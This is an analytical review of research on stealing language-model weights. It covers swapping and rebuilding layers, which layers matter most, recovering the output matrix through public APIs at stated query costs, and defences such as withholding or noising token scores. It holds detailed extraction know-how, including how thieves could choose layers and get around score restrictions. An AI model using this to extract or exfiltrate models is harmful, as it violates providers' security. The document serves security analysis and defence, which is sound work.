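Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, used this to combine two skills. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. Some copies learned from English maths problems, others from general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese. They then replaced the lowest three to five layers of a maths version, and up to two at the top, with those of a language version. Some variants averaged the two versions' weights in the layers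 next to the join. The researchers did no training after the swap.

They tested the result on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems translated into several languages. The table gives average scores, in per cent, with the standard arrangement of layers.

| Language | Public base | Language version | Maths version (host) | Maths version with language layers | Change from host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
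| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 | +2.9 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 | +2.6 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 | −1.2 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 | −4.2 |

Layers from another model kept working without any repair, unlike those in any of the stitched language models. In English, where the host had nothing to gain from Swahili layers, its score fell only from 66.2 to 64.7. The transplant helped more in languages where the host was weak. The host gained almost 3 points in Swahili and Telugu, or about seven problems out of 250, but scored lower in Bengali and Japanese, where the maths version was already much better. The researchers suspect that their Japanese versions were also poorly trained. When they chose the best arrangement of layers for each language after the fact, Bengali showed a gain of 0.4 points, but Japanese remained 2.6 points below the host.

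If the language version were secret and the maths version belonged to the thief, the swap would correspond to a theft of three to seven layers. Bandarkar and colleagues also trained a single model on the Swahili and maths examples together, and it averaged 32.1, compared with 32.4 for the swap. A thief with similar examples could therefore have got practically the same result from one ordinary fine-tuning run instead of stealing the layers.

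Some layers of a fine-tuned model contain little of what the fine-tuning added. When Bandarkar and colleagues reset the first five and last two layers of the maths versions to their public values, the models kept their improvement in maths. Those seven make up more than a fifth of the models' layers, but a thief who stole them to get the maths skill would probably have gained little.

Swapping layers may be harder after heavier fine-tuning. Averaging the layers next to the join had no statistically significant benefit, which Bandarkar and colleagues attribute to the short training, since the versions had little time to diverge. They expect such averaging to become necessary with longer training or larger updates. They do not determine how different two versions can become before they can no longer be recombined.

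### Rebuilding a fine-tuned model from exposed layers

The researchers who swapped layers had both complete models. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging to Model Clone Attacks* (Wu, Hao and Lim, 2026) considers an attacker who has only some layers of a fine-tuned model. In partial merging, several organisations fine-tune the same public model for their own tasks, combine the lower layers of their versions, and each keep their own upper layers private. Wu and colleagues asked whether one participant could reconstruct another's private layers.

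The experiments used the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in three sizes. By default, the participants shared 75% of the layers, or nine of twelve in the two smaller models. The attacker freezes the shared layers and trains a replacement for the missing ones to imitate the victim's outputs on about 100 queries. This combines partial theft with distillation, so the attacker needs access to the running model as well as to its weights.

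Their comparison comes close to the control that Brown and colleagues' experiment lacked. In some scenarios the attacker has the victim's own lower layers, and in others only the merged layers, which combine all participants' changes. The table shows the copy's accuracy when the attacker knows the missing part's architecture, initializes it with the public weights and has none of the victim's training data. The DTD test covers 47 kinds of texture, and the EuroSAT test covers ten kinds of land use in satellite images.

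| CLIP image model | DTD, merged layers | DTD, victim's layers | EuroSAT, merged layers | EuroSAT, victim's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 2.7% | 85.2% | 48.5% | 98.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.5% | 78.4% | 54.7% | 98.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 65.4% | 97.9% | 93.8% | 52.5% |

For ViT-B/32, using the exact layers made the difference between guessing and a good copy on DTD. Measured against the same attack with merged layers, the recovered share would be at least 84% on DTD and 96% on EuroSAT, even if the victim's model had been perfect. Knockoff, an established attack that imitates only the model's answers, reached just 7% on DTD and 52% on EuroSAT.

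The EuroSAT result for the largest model is the opposite. Extra knowledge also hurt with ViT-B/32 on DTD, where giving the attacker some of the victim's training data lowered the score from 85.2% to 62.9%. Since an attacker can ignore extra knowledge, these reversals reflect weaknesses in this particular attack, and the individual scores are less reliable than the general pattern. Four pairs of scenarios differed only in whether the attacker had the victim's layers. Having them helped in every test except the two with the largest model on EuroSAT in which the attacker knew the architecture.

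Wu and colleagues warn in their abstract that exposing even a small fraction of the parameters, training data or structure can let an attacker recover much of the private model's performance. For parameters, this warning needs qualifying, because the attacker in the scores above had three quarters of the layers. When the researchers varied the number of exposed layers, the copies generally improved as more were exposed. On DTD, the copy overtook the partially merged model only once seven layers were exposed. On EuroSAT, it did so at every setting except a single exposed layer. One layer was therefore the least useful number to have, even though the attacker also had the public base model and the victim's answers.

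### What the host lacks

The gap the thief has to fill depends on which kind of relative the host is. A smaller model lacks what the secret model gained from its greater size and its own pretraining. That advantage is spread over the entire network, in directions the host doesn't use. On MMLU, Qwen2-1.5B scores 11 points higher than Qwen2-0.5B. No experiment described here recovered any part of such a gap with one layer, and the stitched language models didn't recover any of it even with a large part of the larger network. To close the gap, the thief would have to supply most of the missing pretraining, much as with an untrained host.

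If the host is the public base of the secret model, it lacks only the fine-tuning, and the stolen layer fits immediately. But the alternative, fine-tuning the base without the stolen layer, is also much cheaper. Bandarkar and colleagues fine-tuned each version on at most 40,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. If the thief can get similar examples, even a layer that contained a proportionate share of the fine-tuning would save only a small part of an already low cost.

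A stolen layer could be worth more if the thief can't repeat the company's fine-tuning, either because it used confidential records or because it involved long, expensive training. Confidential data doesn't by itself make the layer fit the public base model any worse, so a single layer probably has the best chance of being useful when it comes from a model lightly fine-tuned on private data. Long training makes the layer more valuable, but it also moves the weights further from the public base model, so the thief may again need a connecting map. None of these experiments tested a single layer from a language model in either situation.

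## Which layers are worth most

Researchers usually rank a model's layers by removing or scrambling one at a time and measuring how much the model's performance drops. This shows how necessary each layer is to a model that still has all the others. The value of a single stolen layer depends on how much ability it adds to a host model that lacks the rest. A layer that the original model can't work without may add little to the host.

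Low damage from removing a layer can also mislead. If two layers can each do the same job, deleting either one does no harm, so both look dispensable. Removal experiments apply directly only to a thief who lacks just a few layers.

### Resetting and deleting layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, took trained image classifiers, reset one layer at a time to the random weights it had before training, and measured the accuracy without retraining. In a small network for handwritten digits, only the first layer was critical. In VGG networks the lower layers also mattered most, while ResNets had critical layers at several depths. Like transformers, ResNets add each block's output to its input, so much of the signal gets past a faulty block. Resetting one block of ResNet-152, other than the first block of each stage, raised the error on CIFAR-10 only from 8.5%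 to 8.7% on average.

Two further results show that being harmless to reset is a poor measure of a layer's value. The digit network's accuracy fell to chance when any layer was given new random weights instead of the ones it had started from. A thief who lacks a layer also lacks its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues also found that a ResNet performed badly when they reset all of its individually harmless layers together.

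In language models, the deeper layers are the easier ones to lose. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, start from the way a transformer passes on its list of numbers for each token:

output of layer = input + change computed by the layer

If a layer changes its input only slightly, the next layer receives almost the same list of numbers when that layer is removed. But every later layer then works on a slightly wrong input, so the researchers expected removing an early layer to do more harm than removing a late one. They deleted runs of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, connected the remaining layers and repaired the result with light fine-tuning on 164 or 328 million tokens.

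As layers were removed, scores on the MMLU exam stayed nearly level, then dropped abruptly to chance once about 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. After repair, models missing their deepest layers, except the last, did about as well as models missing the layers that changed the list least. A thief whose copy lacks those deep layers might therefore not have to rebuild them.

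However, Llama-2-70B got worse with any amount of deletion on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Its average error in predicting text also rose steadily, even while its MMLU score held. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the shallow layers store much of the model's knowledge and the deeper ones support reasoning. A stolen copy can therefore score well on a knowledge test like MMLU and still lack abilities that a thief wants.

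### Newer measurements of layer importance

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer can leave the direction of its input vector almost unchanged and still matter a great deal. The size of this change is therefore an unreliable measure of a layer's importance. The researchers removed single layers from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo models and compared the loss of accuracy on ten data sets with this measure. Layer 16 of OLMo appeared unimportant by the measure, but removing it substantially reduced accuracy. Gromov and colleagues' deletion results don't depend on the measure being right, because they tested the shortened models directly.

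The layers that matter most also differ between models. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers a Qwen and a Falcon model that combine attention with substitutes that need less computation. In the Qwen model, removing attention from layer 15 caused the largest average drop on MMLU and a science exam, and removing the attention substitute from layer 0, the first layer, caused the second largest. In the Falcon model, removing the substitute from the first layer caused the largest drop.

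Attention parts near the end of a model seem to matter least. Each attention part consists of many small units called heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing one head at a time from the deepest layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B caused an average loss close to zero on MMLU, while the effect in early layers varied by model. Early heads can have a large effect in small models. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that removing one head from the first layer changed about 15% of the tokens that OLMo 1B produced, but only about 5% in OLMo 7B, where the computation is spread across more heads.

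Feed-forward parts, which hold most of a layer's weights, follow a different pattern. *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) finds that they matter most in the middle layers and less than average in the first and last layers. In a 12-layer model, the above-average ones were in layers 3 to 10, and in a 40-layer model they were in layers 5 to 28. These scores are relative within each model, so they don't show how much of the model's ability depends on each part.

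Results also depend on what replaces the missing layer. Gromov and colleagues connect the layers on either side directly, Zhang and colleagues substitute random weights, and *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a test on a small model, SmolLM2-135M, that substitutes the average of the two neighbouring layers. Layers may rank differently from one test to another, and none of the tests covers a thief who trains a proper replacement.

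### Rebuilding missing layers by distillation

*A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that lets customers run its model on their own machines but keeps a few layers in protected hardware. The attacker knows the whole architecture, has the exact weights of every exposed layer and can query the working model. To build a copy, the attacker puts random weights in place of the protected layers and trains them by distillation.

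The victim models were Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Phi-1.5, which have between 1.3 billion and 70 billion weights. Huang and colleagues built the attack set from 51,000 examples, half of them training questions that accompany MMLU and half general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection.

The attack took three forms. FT-all trains the replacement and the exposed layers together on the full model's answers. FT-closed uses the same answers but trains only the replacement. SEM trains the replacement without the exposed layers, to reproduce the internal numbers that the hidden layers pass on. For FT-all and FT-closed, the attacker went through the examples five times, or three times for the largest model. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training covered at most about 130 million tokens. For SEM, the attacker went through the examples 30 times when only the first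 one or two layers were hidden.

The researchers tested these attacks on four protection schemes. Their own scheme, SOLID, hides the first layer or the first two. DarkneTZ hides only the last layer. SAP-DP exposes the first six layers, hides the rest and adds noise to the model's output. The fourth scheme hides the entire model, so the attacker starts with random weights in every layer.

Huang and colleagues divide the copy's score by the original's on each of 16 tests and average the results. In the four models of their main comparison, the copy reached 74% to 89% under FT-all when only the last layer was hidden, 22% to 25% when the first one or two layers were hidden, and 22% to 26% when everything was hidden. The lower figures mostly reflect guessing on multiple-choice questions. The table therefore gives the share recovered above the fully hidden baseline, calculated from the published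 average scores.

| Model | Layers hidden | Hidden at the start | Hidden in the middle | Hidden near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 2 of 80 | −1% | not reported | 72% |
| Llama2-7B | 1 of 32 | −1% | 8% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 of 32 | 0% | 4% | 51% |
| Phi-2 | 2 of 32 | 5% | 63% | 84% |
| Phi-1.5 | 2 of 24 | 2% | 65% | 84% |

The last column refers to the final two layers, except for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, where it refers to the second-to-last layer. An attacker who had all 32 layers of Llama2-7B except the first did no better than one who had none. The form of the attack made little difference. On Llama2-70B, FT-closed and SEM both produced copies with about 78% of the original's score when the last layer was hidden, and about 22% when the first two were hidden.

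The results depended heavily on the test, as they did for Gromov and colleagues. When the 17th layer of Llama2-7B was hidden, the copy scored 43.2 on MMLU, close to the original's 45.8 and far above the 24.5 scored when every layer was hidden. Yet it solved none of the GSM8K problems, while the original solved 20%. Even when only the last layer was hidden, the copy of Llama2-70B kept 97% of the original's MMLU score but only 40% of its score on NaturalQuestions, a test of factual recall. With only the last layer hidden, the copy of Llama2-7B scored higher on MMLU than the original, probably because half of its training examples were questions of the same kind.

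### How far the attack was pushed

More data helped the attacker who lacked the last layer but barely helped the one who lacked the first. When Huang and colleagues enlarged the attack set for Llama2-7B to 500,000 examples, the attacker without the last layer went from recovering 86.5% of the original model's score to 96.9%. The attacker without the first layer went from 25.3% to 25.8%.

Even the largest set is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used to train current models. Fine-tuning on this scale didn't repair a missing early layer, but the results don't show that the repair would take as much compute as training a new model. SEM's failure here is also surprising, because when only the first layer is hidden, the attack trains a single layer on examples of the exact numbers it should produce, which looks much easier than learning to predict text. A better version of the attack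 might succeed, so the figures for early layers are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

The researchers also hid smaller pieces of the first layer of Llama2-7B. The recovered share was about 79% when the attacker lacked only the layer's query and key matrices, 36% when all four attention matrices were missing, and slightly negative when the whole layer was missing. Brown and colleagues transplanted only query and key matrices in their test with Qwen2.5. If an attacker can largely relearn these matrices from a small data set, a host that works again after such a transplant is even weaker evidence of the stolen weights' value.

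### The transition layer

Huang and colleagues first presented the idea at a 2024 workshop, in *Enhancing the Resilience of LLMs Against Grey-Box Extractions*. They called the method EX-Priv and reported that hiding one well-chosen layer of Llama2-7B protected it about as well as hiding all 32. Both versions of the work rely on a theorem about a transition layer, a depth below which a missing layer keeps the copy from working.

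The theorem uses a simplified transformer with L layers, in which the attacker replaces the layer at position αL. Here α runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Each layer consists only of attention:

new X = X + A·X

X has one row of numbers for each token. A holds the attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1 in each row, so A·X gives every token a weighted average of all the rows. Averaging preserves what the tokens share and shrinks the differences between them. The layer adds this average to its input, so the shared part doubles at every layer. The differences grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is between 0 and 1 and depends on how large the layer's weights are allowed to be.

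A replacement layer with the wrong weights introduces some common part of its own, and the layers above it double this (1 − α)L times. Over the whole model, the differences grow by at most (1 + β) to the power L. As L goes to infinity, the common part swamps the differences if 2^(1−α) is greater than 1 + β, which is the same as

α < α* = log₂(2 ÷ (1 + β)).

If the missing layer is below α*, every token ends up with the same list of numbers, so the copy cannot distinguish between tokens. Above α*, some differences survive in at least one model. If β were 0.5, for example, α* would be about 0.42, and losing a layer in the lowest 42% of the model would make all tokens indistinguishable.

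This argument depends mostly on the assumption of unlimited depth. Infinitely many layers magnify even the smallest error, so the copy fails for practically any replacement weights, including ones that are almost exactly right. Real models tolerate small errors. Gromov and colleagues rounded all their models' weights to 4 bits before repairing the models, which still worked. By the same reasoning, an intact model of infinite depth would also collapse unless its tokens had nothing in common to begin with, so the collapse isn't specific to a missing layer. The simplified model also has no feed-forward parts. And the statement about layers above α* means only that a suitable model exists, not that an attacker can relearn the late layers of a model like Llama 2.

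The measurements fit the theorem only loosely. All five models were much easier to copy when the hidden layers were near the end, and in Llama2-7B fine-tuning recovered almost nothing until the hidden layer was around the middle. But from there recovery rose gradually to 80%, whereas the theorem describes a sudden change. Huang and colleagues place the transition at about the 14th layer in Llama2-7B and the 24th in Mistral-7B, although both models have 32 layers. In the two Phi models, only the first pair of layers comes before the transition. OPT-350M, a smaller model they tested separately, doesn't fit the theorem, because hiding its middle layers protected it best. The theorem can't explain these differences without a value of β for each model, and it is better treated as the idea that inspired the experiments than as an explanation of their results.

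### Why early layers are harder to replace

A simpler explanation is that an error in an early layer passes through every layer above it. If the first layer produces nonsense, the other 31 receive inputs unlike any in their training, so their exact weights are of little use. The attacker can also learn little from their responses about how to correct the first layer. When the last layer is missing, the exact layers below it still supply correct inputs, so the attacker only has to train one layer to turn those inputs into known answers.

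Huang and colleagues measured part of this effect by putting random weights into one layer of Llama2-7B and recording the loss before any retraining. The loss was 11.1 with a random first layer, about the same as the 11.2 of a completely random model, but only 3.1 with a random 31st layer. Across different hidden layers, the attack tended to do worse when this initial loss was higher, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98 in four models but only about −0.33 in OPT-350M.

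Work on shortened models also suggests that retraining late layers is a good way to recover lost capability. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (2024) removed a quarter of a model's layers and compared ways of fine-tuning the rest. Retraining just the output layer and the last two layers averaged 55% accuracy on eight tests, compared with 39% for QLoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a compressed model. The clone attack by Wu and colleagues, which rebuilt the top quarter of an image model from about 100 queries, is consistent with this.

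These experiments show that early damage is severe and late damage is often repairable, but they don't prove that the spread of errors is the cause. Another possible cause is that early layers do work that is harder to learn. A defender who has interrupted a theft can still use this pattern. A copy missing only a few late layers may soon work again, while one missing the first layer probably needs much more repair.

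### A single layer on its own

This ranking does not apply to a thief who has only one layer. Removing an early layer does much of its damage by disrupting the 30 or more trained layers above it. An untrained host model has no trained layers to disrupt, so the stolen layer's value there depends only on what its own weights contribute. The removal experiments don't measure that contribution separately.

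Two of the protection schemes come closer to testing whether a given set of layers is enough to recover the model's capability, although Huang and colleagues designed them for another purpose. Under SAP-DP, the attacker has the exact first six layers and has to rebuild the rest. In all four models of the main comparison, the resulting copies scored no better than those made without any stolen weights, though the noise that SAP-DP adds may have hindered the attack. In another test, without noise, the attacker had the last 16 layers of Llama2-7B but not the first 16, and again gained nothing. Neither set of layers was enough on this small budget. Because both results were at the level of guessing, they can't show which end of the model is worth more.

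The best evidence from longer training comes from Sanyal and colleagues, who copied groups of layers into new GPT-2 models. The new models gained more from early layers than from late ones, and they did worse than models trained from scratch when late layers were placed above random ones. Because the experiments used groups of layers, applying the results to a single layer is an inference. The first layer is the most plausible candidate for the most valuable single layer, provided that the thief also has the input embedding. It would then receive exactly the inputs it was trained on, while a later layer would receive noise until the layers below it had learned. But even the first layer would pass its output to untrained layers.

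If the host is the public base of a fine-tuned model, the order may be different again, because a layer's value then depends on how much of the fine-tuning it holds. The maths models of Bandarkar and colleagues kept their improvement without the fine-tuned versions of the outermost layers. The first layer would therefore have been one of the least useful to steal, although removing it entirely would probably have stopped the model from working.

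## The output layer, recovered through the public interface

The output layer is the only layer that researchers have publicly reported taking from commercial language models. They recovered it from answers that any paying customer could receive.

### Why token scores reveal the matrix

A language model calculates its token scores in one last multiplication. By then it has condensed the text so far into an internal vector, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary. To get a token's score, the model multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in the internal vector h and adds up the results:

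scores = W · h

The scores can't vary independently because there are far more of them than there are numbers in the internal vector. Qwen2-1.5B, for example, computes 151,936 scores from 1,536 numbers. An invented model with five tokens and an internal vector of two numbers illustrates the consequence.

| Token | Row of W | Scores when h = (1, 2) | Scores when h = (3, 1) | Scores when h = (−1, 3) |
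|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| E | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 4 |

An outsider sees only the three lists of scores. The third is exactly twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also give some mixture of the first two. Only two of the lists are therefore independent, so the outsider can conclude that the internal vector has two numbers. The number of independent lists is called the rank. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) gives the general rule, known as the softmax bottleneck, that the rank of any collection of score lists is at most the length of the internal vector.

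The outsider can also build a working output matrix by using the first two score lists as its columns. Token A's row is then (1, 3) instead of (1, 0), and token D's is (0, 5) instead of (2, −1). With (2, −1) as the internal vector for the third prompt, the new matrix gives the same five scores as the real one. The new matrix is the real one multiplied by an unknown 2 × 2 matrix, which is a change of coordinates. In this toy model, the outsider can't tell from further answers which matrix is the real one, because lower layers that used the new coordinates would produce identical scores.

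Real transformers rescale their internal vectors, which in principle leaves fewer possibilities. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* shows that the unknown part can be narrowed to a rotation or reflection but, under some formal assumptions, no further. The paper's only efficient method recovers the matrix up to a general change of coordinates. For a model shaped like Qwen2-1.5B, that leaves about 2.4 million numbers undetermined, equal to 1% of the matrix's entries.

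Rounding errors make real score lists look slightly more independent than they are, so researchers count the directions that come before a sudden drop to negligible size. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count was 2,047, and the true length of its internal vector is 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, the count was 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses the other 11 directions.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

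With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five models that the company offered on 1 January 2024. The table gives the cost of the queries.

| Model | Length of internal vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
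| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5. According to the paper's introduction, finding the length for gpt-3.5 cost under $200, but that figure fits only the first of the two versions. The table of results shows that the researchers recovered the whole layer only from ada and babbage. They did not try this on the other three models, to protect their weights, although one passage says that it worked on all five. They deleted the data afterwards.

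The recovered matrices were accurate. After the best possible change of coordinates to align them with the true weights, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. In the open models also tested, a random matrix had an error of about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times as large. Calculating this alignment requires the true weights, so it can measure the attack's accuracy, but a thief couldn't do it.

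### What the output layer is worth to a thief

The output layer makes up a smaller share of the weights in larger models. It accounts for 15% of the weights in Qwen2-1.5B and 1.7% in Qwen2-72B. LLaMA 65B, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an internal vector of 8,192 numbers, has 262 million weights in its output layer, or 0.4% of the total. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the share for gpt-3.5, because the company hasn't published the model's size.

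Carlini and colleagues write that the recovered layer reveals the length of the internal vector, which tends to grow with the total number of weights, and that it might help with other attacks. Changes in the layer could also show how a provider's fine-tuning service works. But the researchers see no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, and no obvious way to recover the layer below, because the calculations there are no longer a plain multiplication. They leave open whether this kind of theft is a greater threat than distillation, which requires only the model's answers.

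The matrix may also contain information about what a model has learned. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) analyses output matrices, without running the model, to find the main directions along which the model chooses between tokens. This analysis suits a matrix copied from a file better than one recovered through an interface, because the recovered matrix may differ from the original by a general change of coordinates, and that changes which directions appear most important.

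A thief who trains a model around the stolen matrix directly saves only a little computation. Keeping the output layer fixed avoids the work of updating its weights, which is a third of the computation needed to train that layer. This saves about 5% of the total training computation per token for Qwen2-1.5B but only around 0.1% for LLaMA 65B. The matrix might also help the other layers learn faster, but this needs to be tested.

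The unknown coordinates probably matter little if the other layers start out random, because those layers can learn to use whatever coordinates the recovered matrix has. The coordinates matter more to a thief who has stolen other layers from the same model by another method. Those layers use the original coordinates, so the thief would need a map between the two coordinate systems, as with layers from two unrelated models.

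### A clone built on the recovered matrix

Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, combined recovery of the output layer with distillation. They first estimated the layer's weight matrix from the answers to fewer than 10,000 queries. They then trained student models with four to eight layers to imitate the original model, keeping the recovered matrix fixed. The whole process took less than 24 hours of computing on graphics cards.

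The researchers report that the six-layer student's internal vectors were 97.6% similar to the teacher's, measured by how closely they point in the same direction. The student's perplexity was 7.31% higher. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.

These figures are weak evidence about large commercial models. The teacher was distilGPT-2, an openly available model with six layers and 81 million weights. Each layer has about 7.1 million, so nearly half of the model's weights are outside the layers, almost all of them in the matrix that the students received ready-made. In a large model, the recovered matrix would be a far smaller share of the weights. The attack also needs an interface that returns exact scores for more tokens than there are numbers in the model's internal vector, which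 for distilGPT-2 means at least 769 scores per answer.

Gharami and colleagues don't report a control in which the same student starts with a random output layer. All five students had the recovered matrix and learned from the teacher's answers, so distillation alone might have produced the same result. They also don't say how well an untrained student with the same matrix would have done, so the 97.6% match has no baseline.

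The perplexities cast doubt on the results. The teacher scored 1,826 and the six-layer student 1,959. By comparison, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 3.07 for GPT-2 Small on web text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 22. DistilGPT-2's smaller size and the different test texts hardly explain such a large gap. Either the evaluation had a fault or the teacher could barely predict the test text. At such high perplexity, a student could come close to the teacher's score after learning little more than how often each token occurs. This may be why the students with four and eight layers also scored within about 10% of the teacher.

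The study also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's token probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match exactly. The six-layer student had a divergence of 15.66. By the study's training formula, a student that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. Unless the published figure uses a different scale, the six-layer student's predictions were further from the teacher's than uniform guessing would have been.

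### Restricting the scores

Restricting the scores that accompany the model's answers addresses this attack. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a server, doesn't stop it, because the thief needs only ordinary answers, which the provider intends to send to customers.

In early 2024, customers of OpenAI and Google could see log-probabilities, which are scores converted to a common scale, for several of the most likely tokens. They could also use a feature called logit bias to raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. After Carlini and colleagues warned the two companies, both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers estimated that the attack costs about ten times as much when a customer can't use both features together. They also showed that it remains possible with logit bias alone, so hiding the log-probabilities isn't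 enough. Removing logit bias would prevent some customers from using it to control what the model writes. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve part of that control and still prevent the attack.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* reports that by July 2026, most commercial providers showed the log-probability of only the token the model had produced and no longer offered logit bias. Its own attack works under these limits, but it estimates the length of the internal vector and does not recover the matrix. Across 32 open models, the estimate was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The attack typically used about 400 billion tokens per model. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, whereas the older attack on ada cost a few dollars. The current restrictions therefore block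 the known way of taking the layer, but they still let some information about a model's size leak.

### Adding noise to the scores

A provider that wants to keep offering scores could alter them slightly instead. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) adapted a method that marks text as machine-written by raising the scores of certain tokens. They aim to make the score lists look independent, so that an attacker can't find the length of the internal vector.

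Simple noise doesn't achieve this. If the provider adds the same numbers to every score list, the rank rises by at most one. If it draws new noise for each answer, an attacker can repeat a prompt and average the noise away. Boyle and colleagues therefore calculate the noise from the internal vector and a secret key. Repeating a prompt then gives the same noise, while the noise for different prompts looks unrelated to anyone without the key.

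Noise can also change which token has the highest score and so make the answers worse. To limit this, the researchers first apply a function called softplus, which keeps the scores in order but squeezes the low ones together near zero:

new score = ln(1 + e^(α × old score)) + noise

The table shows results for Mistral-7B, an open model. The factor α varies at random between 1 and 4 from prompt to prompt. Each version with noise added it to a quarter of the tokens. The third column gives the share of probability that the change moved between tokens.

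| Change to the scores | MMLU score | Probability moved | Hid the length in these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 0% | No |
| Random noise only | 55.3 | 14% | Yes |
| Softplus only | 57.8 | 48% | No |
| Softplus and a fixed increase of 1 | 56.7 | 50% | No |
| Softplus and random noise | 56.6 | 50% | Yes |

Softplus with random noise withstood every attack the researchers tried and lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. Softplus alone failed because an attacker can reverse it. With a fixed increase, an attack estimated a length of about 3,600, close enough to the true figure of 4,096 to be useful.

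Boyle and colleagues don't prove that their defences keep the length hidden, though they describe the defences as robust to any attack of this type. The cryptography guarantees only that the noise looks random to someone without the key. The rest of the evidence is experimental, mostly from attacks with 10,000 prompts, and the researchers call for more work on attacks against the softplus method. They also didn't test whether an attacker could still recover an approximate matrix.

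The defence reduces quality more than the MMLU scores show. An exam score depends mainly on which answer the model ranks highest, and softplus preserves the ranking. But it moves half of the probability to different tokens, so a customer who uses the probabilities to judge the model's confidence would get badly distorted figures. Those customers are the main reason to keep offering token scores. If a provider's customers need only the text, withholding the token scores is the safer choice.

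## One exact layer compared with a compressed copy of the whole model

A thief who can get only a few per cent of a model's bytes out of a server could take either one exact layer or a heavily compressed copy of the whole model. The bytes that hold one layer of Qwen2-1.5B at full precision could instead hold a very rough version of all 28 layers. Published results favour the rough copy, at least for a thief with little computing power, although nobody appears to have tested both options on the same model.

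### How heavy compression works

An uncompressed model usually stores each weight in 16 bits. To reduce this to one or two bits, most methods compress weights in groups. For example, a program can divide a matrix into groups of eight weights, compute a table of 256 typical groups, and replace each group in the matrix with the number of the most similar table entry. A number from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits, which is one bit per weight. The table adds little because all the groups in a large matrix share it. Groups of sixteen would take only half a bit per weight, but they would match the table entries less closely.

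Brown and colleagues base their method for studying theft on this idea. They choose the table entries with k-means clustering, a standard way of grouping similar data. They then subtract the rough version from the original weights and compress the remaining error the same way, for one to four rounds. Each group also gets a scaling factor. To restore the model, they look up the table entries, write out a full-size set of weights and train it further.

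A provider can't use such a copy. Providers compress a model to run it more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work as it is. If the provider unpacked the weights and trained them freely, they would no longer match the table and the saving would disappear. A thief needs the small size only during the transfer, so a copy that barely works is good enough if repairing it costs far less than training a new model.

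### The results for Qwen2

Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B to three sizes and repaired each copy with 1 billion tokens of training. They did the same with Qwen2-7B but used only 50 million tokens. The table gives scores on the MMLU exam and losses on web text. The recovered shares are calculated from those figures, and their baseline is a model that started with random weights and received the same training.

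| Model and bits per parameter | Share of original bytes | MMLU | Recovered share, MMLU | Loss | Recovered share, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 100% | 56.5 | 100% | 3.28 | 100% |
| 2.03 bits | 12.7% | 55.5 | 97% | 3.33 | 98% |
| 1.15 bits | 7.2% | 54.9 | 95% | 3.69 | 85% |
| 0.58 bits | 3.6% | 48.4 | 74% | 4.27 | 65% |
| Random weights | none | 25.6 | 0% | 6.07 | 0% |
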